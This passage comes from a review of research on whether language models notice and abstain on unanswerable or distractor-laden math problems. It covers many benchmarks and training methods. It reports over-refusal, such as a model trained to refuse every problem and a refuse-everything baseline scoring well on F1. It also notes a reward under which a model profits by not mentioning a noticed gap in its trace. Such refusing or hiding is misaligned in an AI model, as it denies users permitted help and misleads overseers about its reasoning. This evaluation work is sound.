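| Source | f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(x) = x + 1. What is g(f(5) − 1)? | 7 |
| Change | f(x) = 2x + 3 and g(x) = x + 1. What is g(f(5) + 1)? | 15 |
| Define | The source question, with a rule that every minus sign means plus | 15 |
| One-shot | The same rule, with an example: read a − b as a + b | 15 |
| Number | The changed question, with Greek letters for the numbers and a key to their values | 15 |
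| Delete | f and g as in the source, followed by "What is the value of g())?" | None |

For the deletions they report a Memory Completion Rate, the share of questions on which the model fills in the missing data in its first response:

MCR = Σ m / N

Here m is 1 if the model fills the gap and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the number of questions. The rate was 74 percent for Skywork-8B, 68 and 56 percent for two small Qwen math models, 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3, 50 percent for GPT-4o and 18 percent for Kimi. Yu and colleagues conclude that such models mainly retrieve sequences from memory.

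Their printed example shows why the rate alone can't establish this. The question asks for the "modulo remainder" of 1 + 2 + … + 12 but leaves out the modulus, the number to divide by. One response used 7 without saying so and got 1. Another stated that the modulus was missing, assumed 10 and got 8. The modulus in the original MATH problem is 4, so neither response restored the deleted number. The openly stated 10 could even be a reasonable reading of a careless question. Counting how often models restored the exact deleted value would be a better test of memory.

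The benchmark is also very small, with variants made from 40 questions. Yu and colleagues say that only some of the deletions made a question unsolvable or incomplete. Rates of 56 and 74 percent are impossible with 40 questions, but all six rates would fit a set of 34. o1-mini was run on the other tests but has no completion rate, so none of the figures covers a leading reasoning model.

The small number of source questions affects the other variants too. GPT-4o solved 97.5 percent of the source questions and 82.5 percent of those with Greek letters, a difference of six questions. DeepSeek-V3 scored 97.5 percent on both. The Greek-letter questions also have different operators from the source questions, so the letters may not have caused all of GPT-4o's errors. In the operator test, GPT-4o fell to 85 percent and o1-mini to 95 percent.

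A larger part of Math-RoB puts three MATH-500 problems into one prompt and asks for the answer to only one. A model that answers more than one gets no credit. One small Qwen model fell from 80.7 to 32.5 percent when asked to solve the third problem, because it tried to solve all three. DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 89.2 percent. These results measure instruction following more than reasoning.

### Contradictions change the ranking

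A problem can also be unanswerable because its conditions conflict. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives an example. In the original problem, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives his daughter $700, so he has $800 left. In the altered version, he donates three quarters of the rest and ends up with minus $200.

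The UMP (Unreasonable Math Problems) benchmark pairs 1,129 flawed questions with the originals, which come from GSM8K, MATH and two competitions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the flawed versions from a set of rules. A similarity filter removed those that differed too much from the original, and people checked and corrected the rest. About two thirds of the flawed questions contain false assumptions or conflicting conditions, and only about 12 percent lack information. The others have confused units or impossible situations.

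DeepSeek-V3 gave each response 1 point for identifying and explaining the flaw, 0.5 for identifying it only partially or vaguely, and 0 for missing it. The absolute score is the average of these grades. The relative score counts only questions whose original version the tested model can solve, since a model that can't do the arithmetic may never reach the contradiction.

Most of the reasoning models did better here. Grok-3 scored 0.891 and R1 0.815, compared with 0.607 for GPT-4o and 0.538 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, which scored 0.594. Training on R1's responses also helped. A Llama model trained this way scored 0.630, while the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.218. The relative scores were almost the same as these (0.824 for R1 and 0.624 for GPT-4o), so differences in mathematical skill don't explain the gap.

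This is nearly the reverse of what Fan and colleagues found with R1 and GPT-4o. One likely reason is that the flaws differ. A reader can see that Kyle's discount is missing before calculating anything, but Zaid's minus $200 appears only at the end, so a model that works through the steps and checks the result has an advantage. The scoring may also favor reasoning models, which express a lot of vague doubt and get half credit for it here, whereas Fan and colleagues gave credit only if the last two paragraphs acknowledged the gap. R1 also wrote the flawed questions, which may have helped it recognize them. We can't tell from the averages how much each of these matters.

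A model could be good at math and still handle flawed problems badly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 89.4 percent of the original problems but scored 0.267 on the flawed ones. Some of the math models also did poorly at judging short phrases such as "there are 2.5 people", which most of the general and reasoning models recognized as unreasonable.

Ma and colleagues agree with Fan and colleagues on length. Reasoning models used phrases such as "rethink" much more often in responses to flawed questions, and those responses repeated more ten-token sequences. Their tokens were also less varied, as measured by entropy divided by the logarithm of the response length. The repetition and variety measures both partly reflect length, because a longer text has more chances to repeat a sequence and reuses common words more often.

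With a short instruction to approach the problems critically, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.9 out of 100 on flawed questions from GSM8K and MATH, up from 43.6. Its accuracy on the original questions fell by only 1.4 points. The same instruction raised a reasoning model of the same size by 6.4 points on the flawed questions and lowered its accuracy on the originals by 2.1 points. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B helped less than the instruction did.

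### When long answers count as failures

Whether R1 beats GPT-4o can depend on how much R1 is allowed to write. *DNR Bench* (short for "Don't Reason"), by Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) and also presented at AAAI 2026, has 150 prompts that call for a brief reply. Fifty are unanswerable questions. The other 100 are split evenly among four kinds: prompts that refer to invented documents, contain faulty arithmetic, surround a simple request with irrelevant detail, or ask something redundant.

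One unanswerable prompt gives the location of a child's concert stall and the tempo of the music as small calculations, then asks for the color of the stage curtains. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote more than 27,000 tokens and repeated the same block of text 120 times, including the suggestion that the number 1 might mean white. GPT-4o gave a correct reply in 300 tokens. Across the benchmark, the reasoning models wrote up to 70 times as much as GPT-4o.

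In the main comparison, a response had to be correct within 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o did so on 42 percent of the unanswerable questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 12 percent, and R1 and o3-mini on none. When the instructions told the models to abstain if necessary, GPT-4o rose to 98 percent and Claude to 82 percent, but R1 reached only 20 percent and o3-mini 2 percent. When Bamgbose and colleagues kept these instructions and removed the token limit, R1 and o3-mini overtook GPT-4o on average across the five categories. The zeros therefore show that these models were slow, but are weak evidence about whether they would eventually have given the right reply.

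Engineers and researchers at the same company answered a sample of 25 prompts without instructions and got 82 percent right, usually in fewer than 20 words. Their replies were also used to test the judge model, GPT-4o-mini. It agreed with the human labels on 87 percent of the good replies but only 70 percent of the bad ones, so it accepted a fair number of bad replies.

### Newer models

Fan and colleagues measured these percentages on models from 2024 and early 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Their finding that responses get much longer when a condition is missing may no longer hold, at least for small models. The four open reasoning models that Tsvilodub and colleagues chose for further training wrote an average of 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones, a ratio of 1.2. Three of the four are newer than R1. The researchers warned the models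 in the prompt that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as they noticed, which probably shortened the responses.

Such warnings make results from different years hard to compare. Golsefid also warned the four models tested in 2026, and they almost always flagged missing information. Fan and colleagues gave no warning, and o3-mini abstained on only 23.7 percent of their GSM8K problems with a condition removed.

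Other 2026 results suggest that the problem persists in models newer than R1 and o1. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports abstention rates of 18.6 to 41.4 percent on under-specified questions, although the lowest rate is for a small model trained on R1's responses. On the 274 questions from Tong and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 20.07 out of 100 and R1 scored 6.20.

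GPT-5's average of 20 is low even on that generous scale, which gives 25 points for openly stating an assumption, 50 for abstaining and 75 for a formula in terms of the unknown. It can have abstained or done better on at most 40 percent of the questions. GPT-5 also graded the responses, though people agreed with about 98 percent of its labels in a sample of its own responses. Tong and colleagues' scores for each type of gap don't add up or average to the totals, so only the large differences between models deserve much weight.

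These results show no consistent difference between reasoning models and other models. GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored highest of the existing models in that comparison, and Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, scored lowest at 4.11. Turning on reasoning mode lowered Qwen3-235B's score from 12.32 to 6.75 but raised Qwen-Plus's from 6.66 to 7.48. GPT-5's score of 20 points is dated, since OpenAI released the model in August 2025 and has released stronger ones since.

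## Noticing that a question cannot be answered, and saying so

Neither R1's guess about Kyle's book nor GPT-5's low score shows whether the model failed to notice that a fact was missing or noticed and answered anyway. The final answer looks the same either way, but a model that didn't notice needs to read more carefully, while one that did needs to act on what it found.

### Two rates and the gap between them

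Gu and colleagues scored the two abilities separately in May 2026. One judge model decides whether the tested model recognized that a necessary condition was missing, and the share of unanswerable questions on which it did so is the detection rate. Another judgment, of whether the model declined to answer, gives the overall abstention rate. A third figure connects them:

Abstention at detection = responses that detect the gap and abstain / responses that detect the gap

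Five annotators read 200 abstaining responses and found that all 200 identified the missing condition. Gu and colleagues therefore calculate the third figure by dividing the abstention rate by the detection rate.

Gu and colleagues used Fan and colleagues' altered math problems, along with questions on history, math, science and medicine. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected 45.3 percent of the unanswerable questions and abstained on 18.6 percent. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected 52.9 percent and abstained on 21.1 percent. Each model therefore abstained on only about 40 percent of the questions it had detected as unanswerable. Gu and colleagues call this mismatch the detection-to-abstention gap.

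Noticing the problem but answering anyway accounts for less than half of the failures. Out of 100 unanswerable questions, the first model abstained on about 19, noticed the problem but answered on 27, and showed no sign of noticing on 55. Even if it had abstained whenever it noticed the problem, it would still have answered more than half of the questions.

These detection rates are far below the rates of doubt that Fan and colleagues found. Gu and colleagues used a stricter standard, which required models to recognize the missing condition itself. The two studies also used different question sets, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the standard.

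The detection judge's instructions state that the question lacks necessary information, and the abstention judge's input includes the correct label for each question. The judges agreed with human annotators on about 96 percent of 300 sampled responses for each task.

### Six reasons not to answer

A deleted number is only one reason to withhold an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorts them by six reasons for withholding an answer.

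| Reason | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified context | The supplied facts leave out something essential | The James problem without the 60 meters |
| Underspecified intent | The question leaves unclear what the user wants | "Who is the prime minister?", with no country given |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" |
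| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail would not help | "How many people will be alive in 2300?" |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | "Is sprinting more fun than swimming?" |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | "Who holds the 60-meter record today?" |

The right response depends on why the question can't be answered. A model should ask the user for the missing length of James's sprints, but it should correct a question that assumes a leopard has wings. Kirichenko and colleagues count all such responses as abstention, including answers that clearly express uncertainty. Their scoring is more lenient than Fan and colleagues', so rates from the two tests aren't comparable.

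Unanswerable math and science questions were made by deleting everything before the final question in problems from GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU. For many word problems, this leaves a bare question such as "How many meters does he run a week?", which is much easier to reject as unanswerable than a story with one number missing.

The models did very well on one set of questions with unknown answers but almost always failed to abstain on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference to average abstention rates among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

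Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average. Abstention also dropped in math and science, where the same training produced more correct answers. The 24 percent figure comes from only two pairs of models, both from early 2025.

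The token limit is unlikely to explain the drop in abstention. The researchers stopped each trace at about 4,000 tokens and then made the model answer, and a model might have needed longer to decide that the question had no answer. But when they varied the limit for s1.1-32B from 512 to 4,096 tokens, longer reasoning raised accuracy and either left abstention unchanged or lowered it. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when they changed its reasoning effort.

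They also tested the copies of the model Tülu 3 that its developers released after each stage of training. Imitating good responses and learning from human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then reduced abstention. This fits the explanation that rewarding correct answers teaches models to produce an answer whenever they can.

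### Asking for the missing fact

A model can output "there isn't enough information" without identifying what is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang) tests whether models can identify the missing information. Each of its underspecified problems lacks one fact, and the model has to choose the question that would supply it.

In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many she has now. With x₀ for the eggs at the start and x₁ for the eggs eaten, the problem becomes

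y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

The model can ask for x₀, ask for x₁, or say that it needs no further information. The correct choice is to ask for x₀, since the problem already gives x₁.

Li, Kim and Wang distinguish this kind of gap from unclear wording. A model first has to turn the words of a problem into quantities and relations, and then solve for the unknown. Unclear wording interferes with the first step, and missing information with the second. In the James problem, "60 meters each" could mean each sprint, for a total of 540 meters, or each session, for a total of 180. Both readings have an answer, so the model needs to ask which one the user meant, or give both. If the sprint length is missing, the total can't be calculated even when the wording is clear. *QuestBench* covers only missing information, and annotators removed ambiguous problems. *AbstentionBench* includes both.

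The best models did well on grade-school problems. OpenAI's o1-preview chose the right question for 91 percent of the word problems and 98 percent of the problems written as equations. It was right on only 50 percent of the logic puzzles and 42 percent of the planning problems, in which a model must find the shortest way to rearrange blocks when part of the starting arrangement is unknown. The logic puzzles and planning problems also average about 38 and 46 variables, compared with 3.5 for the grade-school problems, so a guess is much less likely to be right. A simple search program solved 99.8 percent of the logic puzzles and 93.9 percent of the planning problems.

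A model can fail to identify what is missing from a problem even when it could solve the complete version. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve 4,273 of the 7,500 planning problems once the missing fact was restored, but it chose the right question for only 54 percent of those. The logic puzzles gave a similar result, but the evidence there is weak because a model was counted as able to solve a puzzle if it got one restored version right, and the answer was either true or false. Even the tiny Gemma 2 2B met that standard on 1,101 of 1,150 puzzles, which guessing could largely explain.

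### How a model can score well by refusing everything

Suppose a test has 50 unanswerable questions and 50 answerable ones. The first model abstains on 30 of the unanswerable questions and 2 of the answerable ones, and it solves 45 of the answerable ones. The second model abstains on every question.

| Measure | First model | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions rejected (recall) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
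| Refusals that were right (precision) | 30 of 32 (94%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| F1, which combines recall and precision | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Answerable questions solved | 45 of 50 (90%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Questions handled correctly | 75 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

On unanswerable questions alone, the useless model wins by 40 points. Precision reveals the problem, but F1 makes the two models look fairly similar. F1 is calculated as

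F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 also depends on the mix of questions. If 90 of the 100 questions were unanswerable, a model that refused every question would have an F1 of 0.95. Reporting results separately for answerable and unanswerable questions avoids this problem, because the model would still score zero on the answerable ones.

### Deciding before solving

Gu and colleagues tried to close the gap with a method called Judge-Then-Solve. The model begins its trace by listing what the problem gives, checking whether anything is missing, and writing either "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. In one example, Jenny gives away a third and then a quarter of a pizza and eats 2 slices. The model writes that the total number of slices is missing, then stops.

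The models first learned this format from 1,091 written examples. During reinforcement learning, they then received 1 point for abstaining on an unanswerable question or solving an answerable one, 0 for a wrong answer, and −1 for refusing an answerable question. They received further points for following the format and for acting on their own verdict. A small length adjustment applied only to failures.

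For comparison, the researchers told the original models to check for missing information first. They also trained versions with only the basic reward, labeled "Plain training" here. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns cover answerable questions.

| Model and method | Detected gap | Abstained | Gave an answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-Qwen-14B** | | | | |
| Original | 45.3 | 18.6 | 100.0 | 91.8 |
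| Instruction only | 56.5 | 52.7 | 99.6 | 89.1 |
| Plain training | 64.7 | 52.7 | 99.4 | 90.3 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking** | | | | |
| Original | 52.9 | 21.1 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Instruction only | 72.8 | 65.8 | 98.8 | 94.0 |
| Plain training | 69.4 | 63.6 | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 94.7 | 93.4 |

After Judge-Then-Solve training, both models abstained more than 99 percent of the time when they detected a gap. The format partly guarantees this, because a model that writes "unanswerable" has to stop there. Detection also improved, but the improvement was large only for the first model. For Qwen, a simple instruction improved detection just as much and produced most of the increase in abstention. Both models' responses to unanswerable questions also shrank from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350.

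Performance on answerable questions may have fallen more than the table indicates. For one intermediate version of Qwen, the researchers report an answer rate of 76.8 percent and a correct rate of 89.0 percent, which is possible only if the correct rate leaves out refusals. If the same is true throughout, the share of all answerable questions solved fell from 92 to about 80 percent for the first model and from 97.5 to about 88 percent for Qwen. Gu and colleagues argue that a few more refusals are acceptable in medicine, where an unsupported answer can do harm. Drops this large would make that argument harder to accept.

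### Rewarding models for stopping

In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues instead rewarded models for ending their reasoning soon after they noticed a gap. Their reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here acc is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 5 and then correctly abstains. The reward is 0.625 if the trace runs to 20 sentences and 0.917 if it stops after 6. A trace that never mentions missing information gets no deduction.

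They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, using questions from *AbstentionBench* and *QuestBench*. About 60 percent of the training questions were unanswerable. The tests used 500 other questions from each benchmark, with grade-school problems as the answerable counterpart to *QuestBench*. The models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 points on average according to the results section, though the abstract gives 14.7 percent. Traces became 44 percent shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points.

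A reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention, but it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 2 points and barely shortened the traces. Adding an ordinary length penalty shortened them far more but lowered accuracy by 9 points. The main benefit of the new reward is therefore efficiency. On *AbstentionBench*, excluding subjective questions and those with false premises, the new reward raised abstention in the 4-billion-parameter models from 69 to 77 percent, while the accuracy-only reward raised it to 85 percent. On the answerable questions in this group, the new reward kept accuracy at 72 percent, compared with 69 percent for the accuracy-only reward.

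### Admitting that a problem is too hard

A model may also abstain because it can't solve a problem that has an answer. Arora, Liu and colleagues trained models to do this on answerable math problems in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (October 2026). A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and "I don't know" scores a value c between the two. With c at 0.4, answering raises a model's expected score only if it has more than a 40 percent chance of being right.

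Standard reinforcement learning with this reward can produce a model that refuses everything. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained with c set to 0.4, learned to refuse every training problem. Early in training, refusing can yield more reward than trying. Once the model refuses almost every time, it gives too few correct answers for training to reinforce.

Their method, GracefulRL, makes the training maximize a different quantity:

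(1 − c) × log P(correct) + c × log P(not wrong)

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that never answers correctly does extremely badly, however few mistakes it makes. With the same c, the small model now solved 21 percent of the training problems and abstained on 58 percent.

The researchers also trained the models to adjust their caution according to a sentence in the prompt. On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the most cautious setting reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 percent, while correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. The model could solve at most about a fifth of these problems to begin with, so at this setting it abstained on nearly three quarters of them, mostly in place of wrong answers.

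The training carried over to *AbstentionBench*, although it had included no deliberately unanswerable questions. The average F1 rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary model of the same size. But 44.7 percent of the 8,220 test questions were unanswerable, so a model that refused every question would have an F1 of about 0.62 across the whole set. The average may weight the datasets differently, but 0.677 is less impressive than it looks next to the ordinary model's score. The benchmark also counts a refusal as an error when the question has an answer but is too hard for the model, even though Arora and colleagues want the model to refuse such questions.

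Caution doesn't always reduce success. When the researchers gave the model partial credit for surviving in Minesweeper without finishing the board, losses fell from 17.0 to 6.0 percent and completed games rose from 67.4 to 77.4 percent. They suggest that safer moves led to positions where the model could finish more easily.

### When a warning stays in the trace

If a user sees only "$26" as the price of Kyle's book, the answer looks certain, although the trace shows that R1 assumed the discount. The trace may still describe quite accurately how the model reached its answer. The failure is that the answer omits the warning, so this difference between trace and answer alone isn't evidence that the trace is unfaithful.

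A program could search traces for such warnings. Kirichenko and colleagues tried something similar by giving their judge model the trace as well as the answer. The judge found more expressions of uncertainty but also flagged more answerable questions, especially for s1.1, which is trained to write "Wait" and recheck its work. General doubt is therefore a poor sign that a question is unanswerable. A sentence naming the missing discount should be a better sign, but Gu and colleagues report detection rates only for unanswerable questions, so we can't tell from their results how often such sentences also appear when a question is answerable.

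A model may detect that a question is unanswerable even if its trace contains no warning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, even when they fail to abstain. Its method uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity during reasoning. When the probe indicates that a question is unanswerable, the method stops the trace and prompts the model to abstain.

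Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this method on a Qwen model that they had already told to stop if information was missing. The model abstained correctly about as often as before (79.2 percent, compared with 79.4) and refused a third of the answerable questions. With their own reward, it abstained correctly 83.4 percent of the time and refused 18.4 percent of the answerable questions. The information that a probe can read from a model is not necessarily enough to decide well when to stop.

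Training can also change whether the trace mentions the gap at all. Under Tsvilodub and colleagues' reward, a model that answers an unanswerable question gets 0.5 if its trace never mentions the gap, but only 0.125 if it mentions the gap in sentence 5 of 20. A model that is going to answer anyway therefore scores higher if it doesn't mention the gap. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the first mention stayed in about the same place in the smaller models and came earlier in the largest one. This result is reassuring about timing, but it covers only traces that still mention the gap.

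## Adding irrelevant information to a problem

Leading models of 2022 and 2023 often failed to ignore a distractor, even in problems they could solve without it. Some later models almost always solve easy problems that contain one irrelevant sentence. Longer problems and more numerous or more misleading distractors have continued to cause errors.

### One extra sentence: GSM-IC

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and added one irrelevant sentence just before the question. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. They added that her neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day. Jeanne needs 8 more tickets, with or without that sentence. The distractor's number happens to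 equal the answer, so a model that copied it would be marked correct.

The researchers used templates to vary the added sentence in three ways, which produced 58,052 problems. They named the set GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context). The table shows how often OpenAI's code-davinci-002 answered correctly on a sample of 4,000 problems, with one worked example in the prompt.

| What varies | Harder version | Accuracy | Easier version | Accuracy |
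|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Related to the story (a bus ride) | 63.1% | Unrelated (a shoe size) | 80.7% |
| Person | Linked to a character (Jeanne's neighbor) | 68.3% | Unconnected (Ada) | 76.6% |
| Number | Similar in size to the problem's numbers | 70.2% | Much larger or smaller | 74.6% |

The researchers checked by hand that each added sentence was acceptable English and did not change the problem's answer. They did not check whether the sentences were plausible. In a problem about the ages of Claire and Jessica, for example, the added sentence implies that Claire's father was 14 when she was born.

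The other model in the study was text-davinci-003. Both models belong to OpenAI's GPT-3 family and predate reasoning models. With the same prompt, code-davinci-002 solved 95 percent of the base problems and 72.4 percent of the altered ones. Shi and colleagues also report macro accuracy, which counts a base problem as solved only if the model answers every altered version correctly. By that measure, code-davinci-002 solved 6 percent.

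The 6 percent is less bad than it sounds, because macro accuracy counts a base problem as solved only if the model gets every version right, and the sample contains an average of 40 versions of each. A model that got each version right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 40 right for only 67 percent of the problems (0.99⁴⁰). Macro accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many versions the researchers try.

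A distractor can lead a model to a wrong answer even if the model doesn't use the distractor's number. In one problem, Maria buys bars of soap that cost $8 and last two months each, so a year's supply costs $48. When the problem also mentioned a neighbor who buys shampoo every 10 months, code-davinci-002 answered $96, which is 8 times 12. It left out the 10, but also the fact that each bar lasts two months. With a different prompting method, it used the 10 and answered $960.

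### Clauses that look like part of the calculation: GSM-NoOp

Mirzadeh and colleagues used more misleading distractors in GSM-NoOp, which they published in 2024 along with their template problems. A "no-op" in programming is an instruction that does nothing. In their main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

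This table compares accuracy on the template problems with accuracy on GSM-NoOp.

| Model | Template problems | GSM-NoOp | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

The often-repeated drop of "up to 65%" was for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. It seems to be measured in percentage points from the model's score of 83.7 percent on the full GSM8K test set. The early reasoning model o1-preview dropped about a quarter as much. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that newer models declined more than older ones, but some older models had scores too low to fall far. Gemma 2b, for example, fell from 8.2 to 4.7 percent.

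Some of the mistakes are clear. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the irrelevant detail is that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 percent and answered $261.90. Other cases are more debatable. In one, the question is how much more 10 loaves at $9 each cost than 10 muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models subtracted the donated items first and answered $39. A person might do the same, assuming that the "if" clause was there for a reason.

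Qu and Gomes (2026) point out in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* that the set was never released, so it is hard to know how many of its questions have this weakness. They wrote their own version, along with a control set in which neutral clauses of the same length contain the same numbers. They used these problems to study the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model with 80 layers.

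They found that the model handles a word problem in four stages. It removes the story, plans the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates. To find where each stage happens, they copied internal activity from one version of a problem into another and measured the effect on the output. The distractors disrupted the planning stage, which ends around layer 36. This fits the error in the problem about Oliver's kiwis, where the arithmetic is correct but the plan includes an unnecessary subtraction.

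Qu and Gomes traced the failure to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Some of these heads pushed the model toward the wrong plan, and others pushed against it. Strengthening the second group corrected about half of the failures. Switching off either group made accuracy collapse on problems the model normally solves, so these heads do more than respond to distractors.

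### Many distractors and longer solutions: GSM-DC

GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp add a single distractor to a short problem. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, wanted to control the number of distractors and the length of the solution separately. Their benchmark, GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context), appeared in May 2025. A program generates each problem in three steps:

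1. It builds a directed graph with no loops. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The program then picks out the solution path, the nodes needed to reach the quantity in the question.
2. It adds distractor nodes outside the solution path. Arrows can run from the path to a distractor but not back, so the distractors can't affect the answer.
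3. It turns each node into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

The paper's own example asks how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has. The letters here are added for convenience.

| Node | Quantity | Rule given in the problem | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | T&T Supermarkets, Arts Campus | 3 | 3 | Solution path |
| B | Zion Markets, Science Park | A + 1 | 4 | Solution path |
| C | Meat Markets, Arts Campus | 4 × B | 1 | Solution path, asked for |
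| D | Seafood Supermarkets, Arts Campus | A + B + C | 3 | Distractor |
| E | T&T Supermarkets, Engineering Campus | 4 | 4 | Distractor |

All arithmetic in GSM-DC is modulo 5, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 5. Four times 4 is 16, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the value of C is 1. The solution path is A → B → C. Node D has arrows coming in from all three of these nodes, and E has no arrows, so deleting D and E would leave C unchanged.

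A program reads the model's written steps and gives three scores, each either 0 or 1. Step accuracy requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities the model has already defined. Path accuracy requires the model to use every necessary quantity and no unnecessary ones, whatever numbers it gets. Answer accuracy requires only the final number to be correct. Suppose a model miscalculates B as 0 and therefore gets 0 for C. It passes on path but fails on steps and answer. If it instead answers 1 correctly but also works out the seafood stores, which aren't needed, it passes on answer but fails on path. It presumably also fails on steps, since the researchers describe path accuracy as a looser version of step accuracy.

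Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five reasoning steps and one to fifteen distractors. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43 percent with one distractor to 19 percent with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26 to 2 percent. Answer accuracy also declined but stayed relatively high. Part of the fall in step accuracy may therefore come from extra calculations that did not make the answer wrong.

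The researchers summarize the trend with a power law:

E(m; rs) ∝ m^δ(rs)

E is the error rate, m the number of distractors and rs the number of reasoning steps. The exponent δ measures how quickly the error rate grows as distractors are added. For Grok-3-Beta, δ was about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. Doubling the number of distractors would multiply the error rate by 1.08 on two-step problems and by 1.40 on five-step problems.

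The larger exponent does not match the accuracies in the same paper. Grok-3-Beta's step error on five-step problems rose from 57 to 81 percent as distractors went from one to fifteen, which implies an exponent of about 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would have raised it to 215 percent. Because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent, a power law can hold only over a limited range. The general finding that distractors reduce accuracy more in longer problems may still be right, but the exponents are a poor basis for predictions.

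### Smaller tests with mixed results

In *BanglaMATH*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) added one to four distractors by hand to each of 60 school problems in Bangla. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, the two best of the five models tested, each lost about 20 percent in accuracy when a problem had two distractors. That is a large effect for such capable models, but the printed example raises doubts about the procedure.

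In this example, Sentu has more toy cars than Mintu. If Sentu gave Mintu 2 cars, they would have the same number, but Sentu instead takes 2 from Mintu and ends up with twice as many. They started with 14 and 10. The first distractor is that they had fewer than 25 cars in total, which is true but unnecessary. Gemini changed its answer to 10 and 6, which is wrong because Sentu would end up with three times as many cars. It gave the same wrong answer when the problem also mentioned the price of a car.

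DeepSeek's response to that version includes the phrase "the previous answer remains valid". This suggests that the models received the versions one after another in the same conversation. If so, Gemini's first mistake could have carried over into its later answers, and the versions were not independent tests.

*DAGGER*, which also uses Bangla problems, separates distractors by type. In the problem about James and his sprints, the first type would give the same kind of quantity for someone else, such as "his brother runs 45 meters." The second would give a different property of the same sprints, such as "each sprint takes 10 seconds." The third would describe an event with no effect, such as "he planned a fourth session but canceled it." *DAGGER* reports that the first type caused the most errors, with error rates from 46 to 94 percent depending on the model. With an average of 2.7 distractors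 per problem, ordinary models lost up to 41 points, while two small reasoning models from the Qwen 3 family lost 14 to 20 points. Reasoning training seems to have helped, but the models compared also differ in age and family.

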